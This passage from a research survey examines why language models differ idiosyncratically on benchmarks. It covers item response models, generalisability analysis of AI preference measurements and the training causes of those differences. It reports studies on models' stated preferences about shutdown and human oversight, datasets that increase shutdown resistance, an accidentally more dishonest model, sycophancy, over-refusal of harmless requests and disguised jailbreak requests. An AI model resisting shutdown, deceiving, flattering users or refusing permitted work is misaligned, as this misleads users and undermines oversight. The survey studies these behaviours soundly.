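where θ(j) is the model's overall ability and e(i) is the easiness of the item. Ability plays the part of the level offset and easiness that of the shared pattern. The formula has no term for idiosyncrasy, and this has a strong consequence. For any two models A and B,

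logit p(i, A) − logit p(i, B) = θ(A) − θ(B)

The item's easiness has cancelled out, so if A is more able than B, A is more likely to be right on every item. Suppose A's ability is higher by 1. On an item that B gets right half the time, A is right 73 per cent of the time. On an easier item that B gets right 90 per cent of the time, A is right 96 per cent of the time, so A's lead falls from 23 percentage points to 6.

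In percentage points, the change from 23 to 6 counts as idiosyncrasy, but in logits there is none. Some apparent idiosyncrasy can therefore come from the choice of scale. This may partly explain why Contreras's models differed relatively little on misinformation, where nearly all their answers were safe. A reversal of order is more reliable evidence. If A has a higher rate than B on chemistry but a lower one on law, the reversal remains on any scale that keeps higher rates higher.

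A common extension, the two-parameter model, multiplies the sum of ability and easiness by a positive number for each item. Some items then separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do, but the order of the models is still the same on every item.

Jeon, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping unobserved item-respondent interactions*, give a small example of what the Rasch model leaves out. Two people answer three algebra questions correctly and three geometry questions wrongly, while two others do the reverse. Each person therefore has three right answers, and each question is answered correctly by two people. From these totals, the model gives everyone the same ability and every question the same easiness. It predicts a 50 per cent chance of a correct answer for every person on every question, even though each person got everything right in one subject and everything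 wrong in the other.

### Putting models and questions on a map

To allow for such cases, Jeon and colleagues place people and questions as points on a map and subtract the distance d(i, j) between them:

logit p(i, j) = θ(j) + e(i) − d(i, j)

They call this the latent space item response model. Suppose ability and easiness add up to 2 for two language models on both algebra and geometry. Model A is at distance 1 from algebra and 3 from geometry, and model B is at distance 3 from algebra and 1 from geometry. A then gets 73 per cent of algebra questions and 27 per cent of geometry questions right, and B's scores are the reverse. Jeon and colleagues also multiply the distance by a weight, and when the weight is zero the model reduces to the Rasch model. When they simulated 200 people who followed the Rasch model, all the points were close together in the middle of the map. When they simulated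 two groups whose answers were correlated on different sets of questions, the groups were further apart.

*Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 1,348 language models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The data come from a public leaderboard and include only one response per model and item, but the map can still separate some idiosyncrasy from noise. It describes each model with only three numbers, its ability and two coordinates, which have to fit all 5,761 of the model's responses. The map therefore picks up mainly patterns that recur across many items and models, which noise rarely produces. It treats a peculiarity limited to one model and one item as noise.

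Two of the models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, are tuned versions of Llama 3 70B. OpenBuddy answered 3,743 items correctly and Smaug answered 3,736. Under the Rasch model, OpenBuddy would be very slightly more likely to answer each item correctly. But Smaug did better on logic puzzles with three objects, while OpenBuddy did better on questions about the order of adjectives.

Luo and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, and chance alone would produce some reversals among more than 900,000 possible pairs. Another of their pairs is more convincing. A tuned version of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered 3,253 items correctly, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B answered 3,239. Phi did better on adjective order (92.0 per cent against 56.0), and DeepSeek did better on recognising geometric shapes (55.6 per cent against 21.6). With 250 items per task, each gap is at least eight times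 its standard error, too large to be chance even among so many pairs. Over the entire test, there were 2,158 items that one model got right and the other got wrong. If their successes had been unrelated, there would have been about 2,830, so the models share some strengths, but not many.

### Models that always say yes

The map also revealed a less interesting source of idiosyncrasy, which is a model's tendency to favour one answer whatever the question. The items of Navigation, a yes-or-no task, formed two separate clusters, one containing the 145 items whose correct answer is "No" and the other the 105 whose correct answer is "Yes". The tendency is easiest to see in Web of Lies, another yes-or-no task. A model called BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, as it would if it always answered "Yes". Hebrew-Gemma had exactly the opposite record. Their scores on the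 task are almost equal, and neither score is much evidence of how well the model reasons.

To measure how much the map reflects correct answers, Luo and colleagues took each item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task and counted how many had the same correct answer. They scaled the result so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means all the neighbours match. They then added a term to the formula that gives each model its own bonus or penalty depending on the item's correct answer, such as a bonus whenever that answer is "Yes", and redrew the map. In another version, the bonuses and penalties could also differ between tasks.

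| Correct answer | Items | Original map | Same bonuses for all tasks | Separate bonuses for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or No | 937 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| True or False | 250 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Valid or Invalid | 250 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| A letter (A, B, C and so on) | 4,074 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

On yes-or-no questions, the original map separates items within a task almost perfectly by their correct answer. The effect is much weaker on lettered questions, which make up 71 per cent of the test. These figures describe how items cluster, so they don't give the percentage of idiosyncrasy that comes from favouring certain answers. The new term doesn't capture only a habit of choosing "Yes" or "A", since questions with different correct answers may also differ in content. The clustering also depends partly on how the test scores answers.

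A habit of saying "Yes" is a stable difference between models, so it shows up again when the test is repeated, but it isn't specific to any topic. It raises a model's score wherever "Yes" is correct, so the model would look strong on a topic where most of the answers are "Yes". The effect on comparisons can be large. When Luo and colleagues left the bonuses and penalties out of the models' overall scores without changing any other estimate, Phi fell from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. Half of the models moved by 61 places or more. The new ranking isn't necessarily more accurate, since someone who will use a model with lettered options may want its score to include how it handles them.

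### Predicting withheld answers

Luo and colleagues used 100 of the models to test whether the map had only fitted noise, in which case it would not help to predict responses it had not been fitted to. They withheld about a tenth of the responses, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the withheld ones, repeating this with ten different selections. They compared these predictions with those of a formula that had no map but already gave each model its own bonus or penalty for every combination of task and correct answer.

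Adding the map improved the predictions in all ten selections. The average log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a formula gave to the actual outcome, fell from 0.3538 to 0.3320. This means the typical probability given to the actual outcome rose from about 70 to about 72 per cent. The data used to fit both formulas included the same models and items as the withheld responses, but in other combinations, so the test was easier than predicting a new model or a new task.

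The small gain of two percentage points measures only part of the idiosyncrasy. It comes from the map distinguishing between items that belong to the same task and have the same correct answer. It excludes differences like the one between Phi and DeepSeek on adjectives and shapes, because the comparison formula already included each model's performance on each task.

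## How much of the difference belongs to the test and not to the model?

Repeating a test separates idiosyncrasy from noise, but only for that test's prompt format and scoring method. If model A refuses more chemistry requests than expected in every round, the cause may be how A treats chemistry in general, or only how it responds to chemistry requests in that format. In the second case, the difference is repeatable but could vanish or reverse in another format, so it reflects the combination of model and test.

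In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found such a reversal after giving five models the same questions in two formats, multiple choice and free answer. One set of questions tested for social bias, the other for sycophancy, which is agreeing with whatever opinion the user had expressed. The table shows the percentage of unbiased or non-sycophantic answers from two of the models.

| Model | Bias, multiple choice | Bias, free answer | Sycophancy, multiple choice | Sycophancy, free answer |
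|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 42.1 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.2 minus Opus | −5.8 | −0.8 | +15.0 | −15.0 |

Resisting flattery seems to be a particular strength of GPT-5.2 in multiple choice but a particular weakness with free answers. Subtracting the gap on bias from the gap on sycophancy gives an interaction of +20.8 points in multiple choice and −14.2 points with free answers.

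The 30-point swing on sycophancy is about 2.6 times its standard error, cautiously estimated for 70 questions. The evidence is good but not overwhelming, because this was the largest difference between any two of the five models. The scoring also changed with the format, since a program read off the chosen letters and another model judged the free answers. The swing can therefore be attributed only to the question format and the scoring together.

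### Dividing variance among models, topics and instruments

Generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, offers a way to measure how much depends on the instrument. It treats each measurement as a sample from all those that someone could have made. The conditions that may vary between measurements, such as the instrument, are called facets. If every model faces every topic through every instrument several times, a researcher can estimate a separate variance for each facet and each combination of facets. Besides the noise variance σ²(ε), two variances matter for idiosyncrasy:

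- σ²(MT) is the variance of those deviations by model and topic that stay the same whatever the instrument.
- σ²(MTI) is the variance of deviations by model and topic that change with the instrument.

A test with one instrument can't separate σ²(MT) from σ²(MTI), however often researchers repeat it. To express how far a profile would hold up with other instruments, they calculate a generalisability coefficient, G. For n instruments and K repeats with each,

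G = σ²(MT) / (σ²(MT) + σ²(MTI)/n + σ²(ε)/(nK))

G ranges from 0 to 1. It is roughly the expected correlation between a model's deviations in this test and those in a second test with n new instruments. More repeats shrink only the last term, so they can't make up for having too few instruments.

### Five ways to ask what a model prefers

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied the theory to research on AI welfare, where published findings about models' preferences disagree. Earlier studies had used different models, different outcomes and different instruments, so nobody could tell which of these caused the disagreement. Hung asked eight models about the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown, human oversight and the loss of memory between conversations, through five instruments:

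- a choice between two described states
- a game in which the model collects points until a stated cost becomes too high, with the cost given in numbers
- the same kind of game with the cost given in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth how much of another
- a question about which state the model would choose if asked

With five repeats, this produced 11,400 scored answers. Hung standardised each model's scores on each instrument, which removes differences in average level and puts the five kinds of score on one scale. The method needs a score in every cell, and three models had too many gaps, so the results below cover five models.

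| Source of variance | Share of total (%) |
|---|---|
| Outcome: shared pattern that holds for all instruments | 17.9 |
| Outcome and instrument: shared pattern that changes with the instrument | 29.7 |
| Model and outcome: idiosyncrasy that holds for all instruments | 2.7 |
| Model, outcome and instrument: idiosyncrasy that changes with the instrument | 18.6 |
| Noise | 31.1 |

Of the variance that separates one model's profile from another's, 87.6 per cent depends on the instrument, and 12.4 per cent remains when the instrument changes. The pattern that models share also depends on the instrument. Hung's figures imply that, without noise, two models' profiles from the same instrument would correlate at about 0.69, while one model's profiles from two different instruments would correlate at only about 0.30.

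The scores would appear to depend somewhat on the instrument even if they didn't, because some are more precise than others. A score from the forced choices rests on 30 comparisons, while a score from the points games rests on only five levels of cost. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies of the same size in which a single profile for each model determined its answers to all five instruments. The apparent dependence in these simulations averaged 27.8 per cent, with a 95th percentile of 36.5 and a maximum of 44.2. The figure from the actual study is about twice that maximum. It stayed between 77.7 and 93.4 per cent when Hung left out any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that don't fit the game with verbal costs.

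The three variances are 0.0279 for σ²(MT), 0.1963 for σ²(MTI) and 0.3279 for σ²(ε). With five instruments and five repeats,

G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

With five instruments and five repeats, G is 0.348. It falls to 0.096 with one instrument and five repeats, and to 0.051 with a single answer. Unlimited repeats of one instrument would raise it only to 0.124, the share that remains when the instrument changes. Starting from five instruments and five repeats, doubling the repeats raises G to 0.378, while doubling the instruments raises it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80, the usual standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments.

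Individual outcomes differ widely from the average. Hung also calculated a coefficient for each outcome, which shows how well the differences between models on that outcome generalise. It was 0.894 for human oversight, 0.769 for being criticised and 0.305 for shutdown. It was zero for four outcomes, including memory and the deletion of a model's weights. The highest coefficients are probably partly due to luck, since they are based on only five models and are the largest of 15, but an idiosyncrasy that holds across instruments seems possible for some outcomes.

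### What the 87.6 per cent leaves open

Hung excluded Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3, a retrained version of Llama, from the study, which was done in a short research sprint in August 2026. Claude refused 18.4 per cent of the questions and answered zero to every scored question about exchange rates. Its average profile correlated with the other models' profiles at no more than 0.54, while those of the five remaining models correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.95. The exclusions may therefore have removed some of the most distinctive profiles and made idiosyncrasy look less stable than it is.

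The five instruments may also measure different things. Averaged over all eight models, the profiles from the forced choices and the predicted choices correlated at 0.99, and those from the two points games at 0.86. But the forced choices correlated at only 0.01 with the points game that uses numbers and at −0.29 with the one that uses words. Hung couldn't fully rule out that the negative figure comes from scoring the verbal game in the wrong direction. Preferring shutdown to some other outcome differs from accepting shutdown in exchange for points, so a model could answer both questions consistently and still produce two different rankings. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing counts prompts as variants of one measurement only if they share the task, content, answer format and scoring. Hung's instruments would not meet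 that standard. If they measure five different things, their disagreement is less surprising, but then none of them can be taken as a measure of what a model "prefers" in general.

All five instruments record models' answers to hypothetical questions. Hung planned a sixth, a task in which the model would have acted on its preferences, but didn't build it. The 87.6 per cent figure therefore can't be applied to refusals or reward hacking.

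### Smaller changes of wording

Changes that leave the task the same can also alter comparisons between models. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, added typos, stray characters and paraphrases to standard exam questions, and a single such change altered the ranking of models in 63 per cent of cases. These changes matter for idiosyncrasy if they affect models unequally. In the worst cases, typos and similar damage to words lowered every model's score by between 6 and 10 percentage points. Stray characters around the prompt lowered GPT-5's score by less than one point and Llama 3.1 8B's by almost 22. For some models, such changes accounted for up to half the variance in whether an answer was right, but this is an upper limit, because one run per prompt isn't enough to separate the effect of the changes from random variation.

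Much of the effect can come from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave models exam questions with 12 different prompts. They first used a common shortcut, which scores the option the model gives the highest probability and ignores its written answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the rankings of four open models under different prompts correlated at only 0.30 on average. When another model judged the written answers, the correlation rose to 0.92. When people checked one model's answers, 86 per cent of the questions had the same verdict under all 12 prompts. The figure was 52 per cent on GPQA, a harder test, so better scoring doesn't remove all of the sensitivity to the prompt.

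When a model acts as the judge, the wording of its prompt can change how the tested models rank. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares safety rankings of six models under 12 versions of the judge's prompt. The average agreement between rankings was 0.89 on Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The safest and least safe models kept their places, while models in the middle swapped. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports much lower agreement, a τ of 0.18, for four models on a reading test after the judge's prompt was paraphrased.

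Sensitivity to the judge's prompt also varied greatly between categories of harm, which matters for topic-by-topic comparisons. If a judge is strict about copyright with every model, only the shared pattern changes, but if it is strict only when an answer is in Claude's style, the result appears to be an idiosyncrasy of Claude.

The wording can also change what a model does before it answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, asked six open models questions about molecules in five wordings and let them call a program that computes the answer. For a typical pair of models, the gap in accuracy varied by 17 points across the wordings. When the prompt already contained the program's result, the gap varied by only 2 points. Models that called the program were almost always right, but some called it less often under certain wordings.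 When asked to count the atoms in one molecule, Qwen3-8B used the program under four wordings. Under the fifth, which put the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. There was no such instability on the molecule questions when the models used their built-in format for calling tools.

Models aren't always sensitive to prompts. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also uses generalisability theory, with three common prompting strategies as the instruments, and finds that the prompt, including its interaction with the model, accounts for little variance compared with other sources.

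### What this does to a single safety score

Gringras's main experiment tested whether a model's safety scores change when it runs inside a scaffold, a program that organises calls to the model and its use of tools. It ran six models on four safety tests, both directly and in three scaffolds, and produced 60,112 scored answers. The tests covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether a model refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones.

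Gringras then asked how reliably an average over the tests ranks the models, treating both the tests and the scaffolds as facets. The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, so the average could be anything from a worthless index to a very good one. The interval is so wide mainly because only five models had complete data. The estimate also varies greatly with the analysis, from 0.58 without the sycophancy test to 0 on the data before exclusions.

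The interaction of model and test made up 58.8 per cent of the random variance, so the ranking depends heavily on which tests go into the average. When the models answered directly, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average, at 89.6 per cent, and Opus 4.6 was second, at 85.2. But Gemini's average excluded sycophancy, by far the hardest test, on which no model scored above 49 per cent. Gringras had to discard Gemini's answers to that test because an older model had produced them. Without the sycophancy test, Opus's average would have been at least 93 per cent, higher than Gemini's on the same three tests.

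This interaction is error for someone who wants a single index, but it is what someone looking for each model's weaknesses wants to measure. It may still include effects of the test, because each test combines a behaviour with its own format and scoring. The reversal between GPT-5.2 and Opus shows how much format and scoring can matter.

The scaffolds had less influence on the models' profiles. The interaction of model and test accounted for 1.9 per cent of the variance between individual answers, and the interaction of model, test and scaffold for about 0.8 per cent. The models' strengths and weaknesses across the four tests were therefore mostly the same in every scaffold, unlike the preferences in Hung's study.

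Large exceptions came from the scaffold that splits a question into parts and handles each in a separate call. On sycophancy, it lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. This scaffold usually dropped the answer options from the parts, which changes the question's format without the tester noticing. When Gringras put the options back in a smaller experiment on bias and truthfulness, four of five models regained between 40 and 91 per cent of what they had lost, while Llama 4 regained nothing.

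### Do repeatable deviations answer the objection?

Flaws in a test are often a bigger problem than noise. In the reasoning tests by Potatmitis and colleagues, differences between whole runs were small compared with the interactions, and after 30 runs the typical 95 per cent confidence interval for a score was less than two percentage points wide. But a precise score can still be wrong. When the researchers improved their prompts and the program that reads the answers, average scores rose for all ten reasoning strategies they tested on one model, while the spread between runs hardly changed. Repeating the original test would not have shown that its scores were too low.

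The same limit applies to evidence that some behaviour rates are reliable. Blandfort and Pawar estimate a noise ceiling for each model and test, which guards against mistaking noise for a profile. A high ceiling means that the same test would give similar rates if repeated, but another test of the same behaviour might give different ones.

A stronger reply is that a model's deviations can be coherent across different questions, as Kriegmair and Wulff found for 14 scales on which models rated words. Noise can't produce that coherence, but a shared instrument might. For concreteness and for positive and negative valence, Kriegmair and Wulff told the model that it was taking part in a psychology experiment and required a single number as the answer. A model with an unusual way of turning impressions into numbers could deviate coherently on many such scales. The result shows that the deviations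 extend beyond one question, but not that they would appear in a forced choice.

The objection matters more for some uses of a measurement than for others. A company that will use a model in one fixed format needs to know how the model behaves in that format, so a result that holds only there is still the right one to measure. Refusal rates for realistic requests are close to this case, if the test covers the range of wordings that users choose. But a claim that a model values human oversight or is prone to flattery is about its behaviour across formats, so it needs evidence from more than one.

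### Evidence that an idiosyncrasy belongs to the model

If a tester finds that A's refusal rate on chemistry requests is 10 points higher than expected, they can attribute this to A only after testing every model on every topic with several instruments, with repeats. The instruments should differ as much as the situations the claim covers. For refusals, they could include plain questions, long conversations and tasks that involve using tools, scored by more than one method. Five paraphrases of one questionnaire would probably agree with each other, as Hung's two points games did, but their agreement would be weak evidence that the difference belongs to A.

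The tester could then estimate σ²(MT) and σ²(MTI) and compare the results with simulations that contain no instrument effect, as Hung did. A more direct check is to measure each model's deviations on all but one instrument and use them to predict its deviations on the remaining one. If the deviations depended on the instrument as strongly as in Hung's study, those from any two instruments would correlate at only about 0.12, even without noise. If they did not depend on the instrument at all, the correlation would be close to 1. A's extra refusals on chemistry would count as A's own if they reappeared on the remaining instrument and A's deviations on the other instruments predicted them better than B's did.

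## Why do models trained in similar ways come apart?

If model A really refuses more chemistry requests than other models, the cause must be in how its developer built it. Companies build chat models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers turn this base model into an assistant. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. They then use preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and often reinforcement learning. Many companies then add filters around the finished model. Differences between models can arise at each of these steps, but researchers have tested some possible causes much better than others.

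### Why assistants share so much

In *The Persona Selection Model*, written for Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an account of how assistants work that also suggests why they are so alike. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, because predicting a speech or a forum post takes some idea of who wrote it. Post-training then brings out and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. Training a model on a particular answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

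Developers pretrain on much of the same text, and most want a helpful, knowledgeable assistant, so by this account their models should end up with similar characters. Newer models also learn from text about older chatbots, which may increase the resemblance.

Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model then expressed a wish to harm people, although the training data contained no such statements. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the same code did not have this broad effect, perhaps because writing insecure code on request is not a sign of bad character.

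This evidence is about how one model changes in training, not how two models differ. A general trait such as caution should also affect behaviour on many topics, so the account explains shared patterns and differences in overall level more easily than idiosyncrasy. It doesn't explain why two equally cautious models would be cautious about different topics. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is.

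### Chance in pretraining

A pretraining run starts from random weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and goes through its texts in random order. A number called the seed determines both. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared models that differed only in their seed. They used five models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and compared the probabilities the models gave to the next token. If two models give token s the probabilities p(s) and q(s), the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

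KL = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s))

summed over all tokens. It is zero if the two models give every token the same probability. The average over many passages of text went through four phases during training:

1. Until about step 16, every model gives nearly the same probability to every token, so the models are alike simply because they have learned almost nothing.
2. From step 16 to step 256, they become more alike as they learn how common each token is.
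3. From step 256 to step 2,000, they move sharply apart as they start to use the context.
4. After that, they slowly become more alike again. Larger models do so faster, while the smallest end up further apart than they began.

The models' predictions kept improving even in the third phase, so the models were getting better in different ways. By the end, they agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the", but much less on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Chance may therefore have more effect on what a model writes about than on its grammar. But these models are tiny and had no post-training, so we can't tell from this study how much chance affects how an assistant behaves.

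In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested behaviour directly. They used 75 base models of 1 billion weights, three for each of 25 collections of pretraining text. They gave two copies of each base model the same safety post-training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models. Each model then responded 20 times to each of 3,212 harmful requests that were disguised to get past safety training. The researchers correlated the models' refusal rates across requests and corrected the correlations for noise.

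| What the two models share | Correlation of refusal rates |
|---|---|
| Post-training examples, pretraining text and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Post-training examples and pretraining text | 0.811 |
| Post-training examples only | 0.779 |

The profiles of models pretrained on different text still correlate at 0.779, which leaves 0.221 for the differences between them. The particular pretraining run accounts for 0.173 of this (78 per cent), the choice of text for 0.032 (about 14 per cent), and the order of the post-training examples for 7 per cent. Chance in pretraining therefore explains most of the idiosyncrasy in this set of models. It explains less of the variation in their average refusal rates. There the pretraining run accounts for 32 per cent of the variance and the text for 49 per cent, though both estimates are imprecise.

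Reusing a seed doesn't reproduce a profile. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. Models from runs with this seed correlated at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for runs on the same text with different seeds. The two repeats used the same hardware and software, yet their models correlated at only 0.851. Tiny variations in how graphics processors do arithmetic were apparently enough to produce a different profile.

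The gap between sharing a pretraining run and sharing only the text appeared for all 25 collections of text. It also appeared with other safety data, and when Chang and colleagues themselves judged a sample of the answers. It was smaller for models with 1 billion weights (0.171) than for those with 150 million (0.204) or 300 million (0.211), so chance may matter less in much larger models. They did not test any models that large, because the comparison takes several complete pretraining runs. The correlations cover only the disguised harmful requests, so the 78 per cent may not hold for sycophancy or ordinary refusals.

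### Same base model, different post-training

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, compared different kinds of post-training on the same base model. Their main test uses 240 short accounts of something a person did. For each account, the researchers write the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and then have the user disagree. They measure how much more often the model gives up this verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark. The average over all accounts is the amount of yielding. They call the list of results for each account the item map, which is a profile with single accounts in place of topics.

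Hermes-3 and Meta's own assistant were both trained from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, but they responded differently when a user disagreed with their verdict on a story. In the story, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend who is dangerously allergic to nuts. The user's disagreement raised the probability that Hermes-3 would give up its verdict from 0.12 to 0.94, while for Meta's assistant the probability rose only from 0.49 to 0.60.

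To find out when these differences arise, Huang and Cai predicted each finished model's map from saved versions of the model (checkpoints) and from other models built on the same base. They first made a prediction using only how the checkpoint or other model answers without pressure. They then added its map and calculated the share of the remaining error that disappeared:

I = 1 − (error with the map) / (error without the map)

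For Tülu 3 8B, another model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the checkpoint after preference training removed 85 per cent of the remaining error, and another model from the same base removed 19 per cent. In six such comparisons, the model's own checkpoint from that stage removed at least 85 per cent, the best relative at most 44 per cent and the base model at most 15 per cent. (These figures are for cases where the user states an opposing opinion, not just doubt.)

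Post-training therefore largely determines which accounts a model yields on. It has less effect on how much the model yields. Most of the models already yielded before post-training, and the amount typically rose or fell by only 0.11 between the base model and the finished model.

Supervised fine-tuning and preference training seem to cause most of the differences between models. Five versions of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning without any example answers, and the base model's map removed between 33 and 94 per cent of the error for them. For the two OLMo-3 7B assistants with all the usual stages, it removed less than 10 per cent. Those two assistants even share their first round of fine-tuning, yet neither was much use for predicting the other. Huang and Cai could not isolate a single cause, because the data, the methods and the length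 of training all changed together.

These results do not necessarily contradict those of Chang and colleagues, who trace most of the difference to pretraining, because each study could detect only the effects of what it varied. Chang and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training examples, while Huang and Cai compared models with the same base. The two studies also measured different behaviours.

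A base model can also affect how the post-trained model behaves in ways that are not visible in the base model's own answers. When Huang and Cai added the base model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) to their predictions, they removed another 7 to 18 per cent of the error. Activations from unrelated models also helped a little, so part of this gain is not specific to the base model. Still, pretraining may leave differences that affect behaviour only after post-training.

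### Patterns that nobody meant to teach

Developers assemble post-training data from separate collections, each for a particular purpose. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that models also learn accidental features of these collections. If the coding requests in the data use unusually formal language, for example, a model may learn to answer formal requests with code. Two companies with the same aims but different collections would then produce models with different quirks.

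In one such quirk, Claude Haiku 4.5 answers "Is 5+8=13?" by saying that this is incorrect and the correct answer is 13. Marks and colleagues discuss a nearly identical case and suggest that the model is trying to portray an Assistant with contradictory traits. Murray and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that something in the form of the question triggers a habit of contradicting the user.

They built a program that searches for such failures by repeatedly writing prompts and concentrating on the features that produced the worst answers. The table shows the percentage of the final 75 prompts on which each of three Claude models behaved inappropriately.

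| Model | Contradicts the user wrongly | Ignores distress or other needs | Uses code needlessly | Refuses a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 100 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 100 |
| Opus 4.5 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 1 |

No model is best or worst in every column, even though all three come from the same company and the same generation. The program searched for failures separately in each model, so the percentages don't measure how often the behaviours occur in normal use, and a low figure may only mean that the search went badly.

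The cause is also uncertain for these three models, because Anthropic doesn't publish their training data. Tülu 3's developers do publish its data, and Murray and colleagues traced many of the model's failures to specific patterns in it. They also removed data and retrained to check that the patterns caused the failures and weren't just correlated with them.

The link between data and behaviour can be much harder to see. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a fixed method on many datasets of about 150 examples each. They collected 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary training data but increase one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Only the data varied, so the differences in behaviour must come from the data. Machine-learning researchers who read 64 of the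 datasets correctly predicted which behaviour each would increase 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A leading language model was right 86 per cent of the time.

Ye and colleagues searched for datasets with surprising effects, so their collection doesn't show how common such effects are. But they cite a report from Anthropic that a dataset of business skills accidentally made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which the company discovered only after releasing the model. Many of the 6,575 datasets in the collection had the same effect on models of other families and sizes, though training one trait doesn't change other traits in the same way in every model.

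### Gaps in written guidance

Some companies write detailed documents about how their models should behave and use these documents in training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) propose that models diverge where such a document contradicts itself or leaves a question open, because training then rewards different answers in similar cases.

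They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that bring the two values in a pair into conflict. In one request, a user who is about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The main analysis covers more than 300,000 such requests and 12 models, five each from Anthropic and OpenAI and one each from Google and xAI.

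For each scenario, Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale of possible answers for each of the two values, from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly in favour). It then placed all 12 models' answers on these scales. The disagreement D is the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever value divides them more:

D = max(SD on value 1, SD on value 2)

If D is at least 1.5, at least two models are 3 or more points apart, which is the distance from neutral to either extreme. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and in more than 70,000, most models diverged widely.

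Models from the same company often disagreed too. After removing similar scenarios, Zhang and colleagues still had 26,295 with a D of at least 1.5 among the five OpenAI models and 20,790 among the five Claude models. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, were at least 3 points apart in 10,160 scenarios. Some of this disagreement must be noise, because the scores come from one answer per model and selecting scenarios with high disagreement also selects for noise.

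To test the link with written guidance, Zhang and colleagues had three language models judge whether the five OpenAI models' answers complied with OpenAI's published specification. All five failed in 1.1 per cent of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1 per cent of scenarios with high disagreement among them. Across finer levels of disagreement, the share rose from 0.7 per cent at the lowest to 9.7 per cent at the highest.

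Zhang and colleagues argue that at least one of five very different answers should comply with a clear specification, so if all five fail, the specification is probably flawed. In one of their examples, the specification requires models to assume that users mean well and to avoid helping with anything harmful, so both answering and refusing break a rule.

This evidence is only correlational, because Zhang and colleagues did not rewrite an unclear passage and retrain a model to see whether the disagreement disappeared. Some requests may be hard, so that models disagree about them and handle them badly regardless of the specification. The judges also agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

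The results also suggest that gaps in the specification are not the main cause of disagreement. In 17.9 per cent of the scenarios with high disagreement among the OpenAI models, all five complied, so the specification allowed very different answers. In another 5.1 per cent, all five failed. In the remaining 77 per cent, the judges found that some answers complied and others did not, so on their reading the models differed in how well they followed the specification. The role of unclear guidance may be larger, because the judges could also call an answer ambiguous, which Zhang and colleagues counted as a failure.

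### Filters around the model

Some differences between products come from the filters around the models rather than the models themselves. A classifier can block a request before or while the model answers, the model can write a refusal, or another filter can remove the finished answer. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, separated these cases using the status codes that companies' servers return with each response, instead of guessing the cause of each refusal from its wording.

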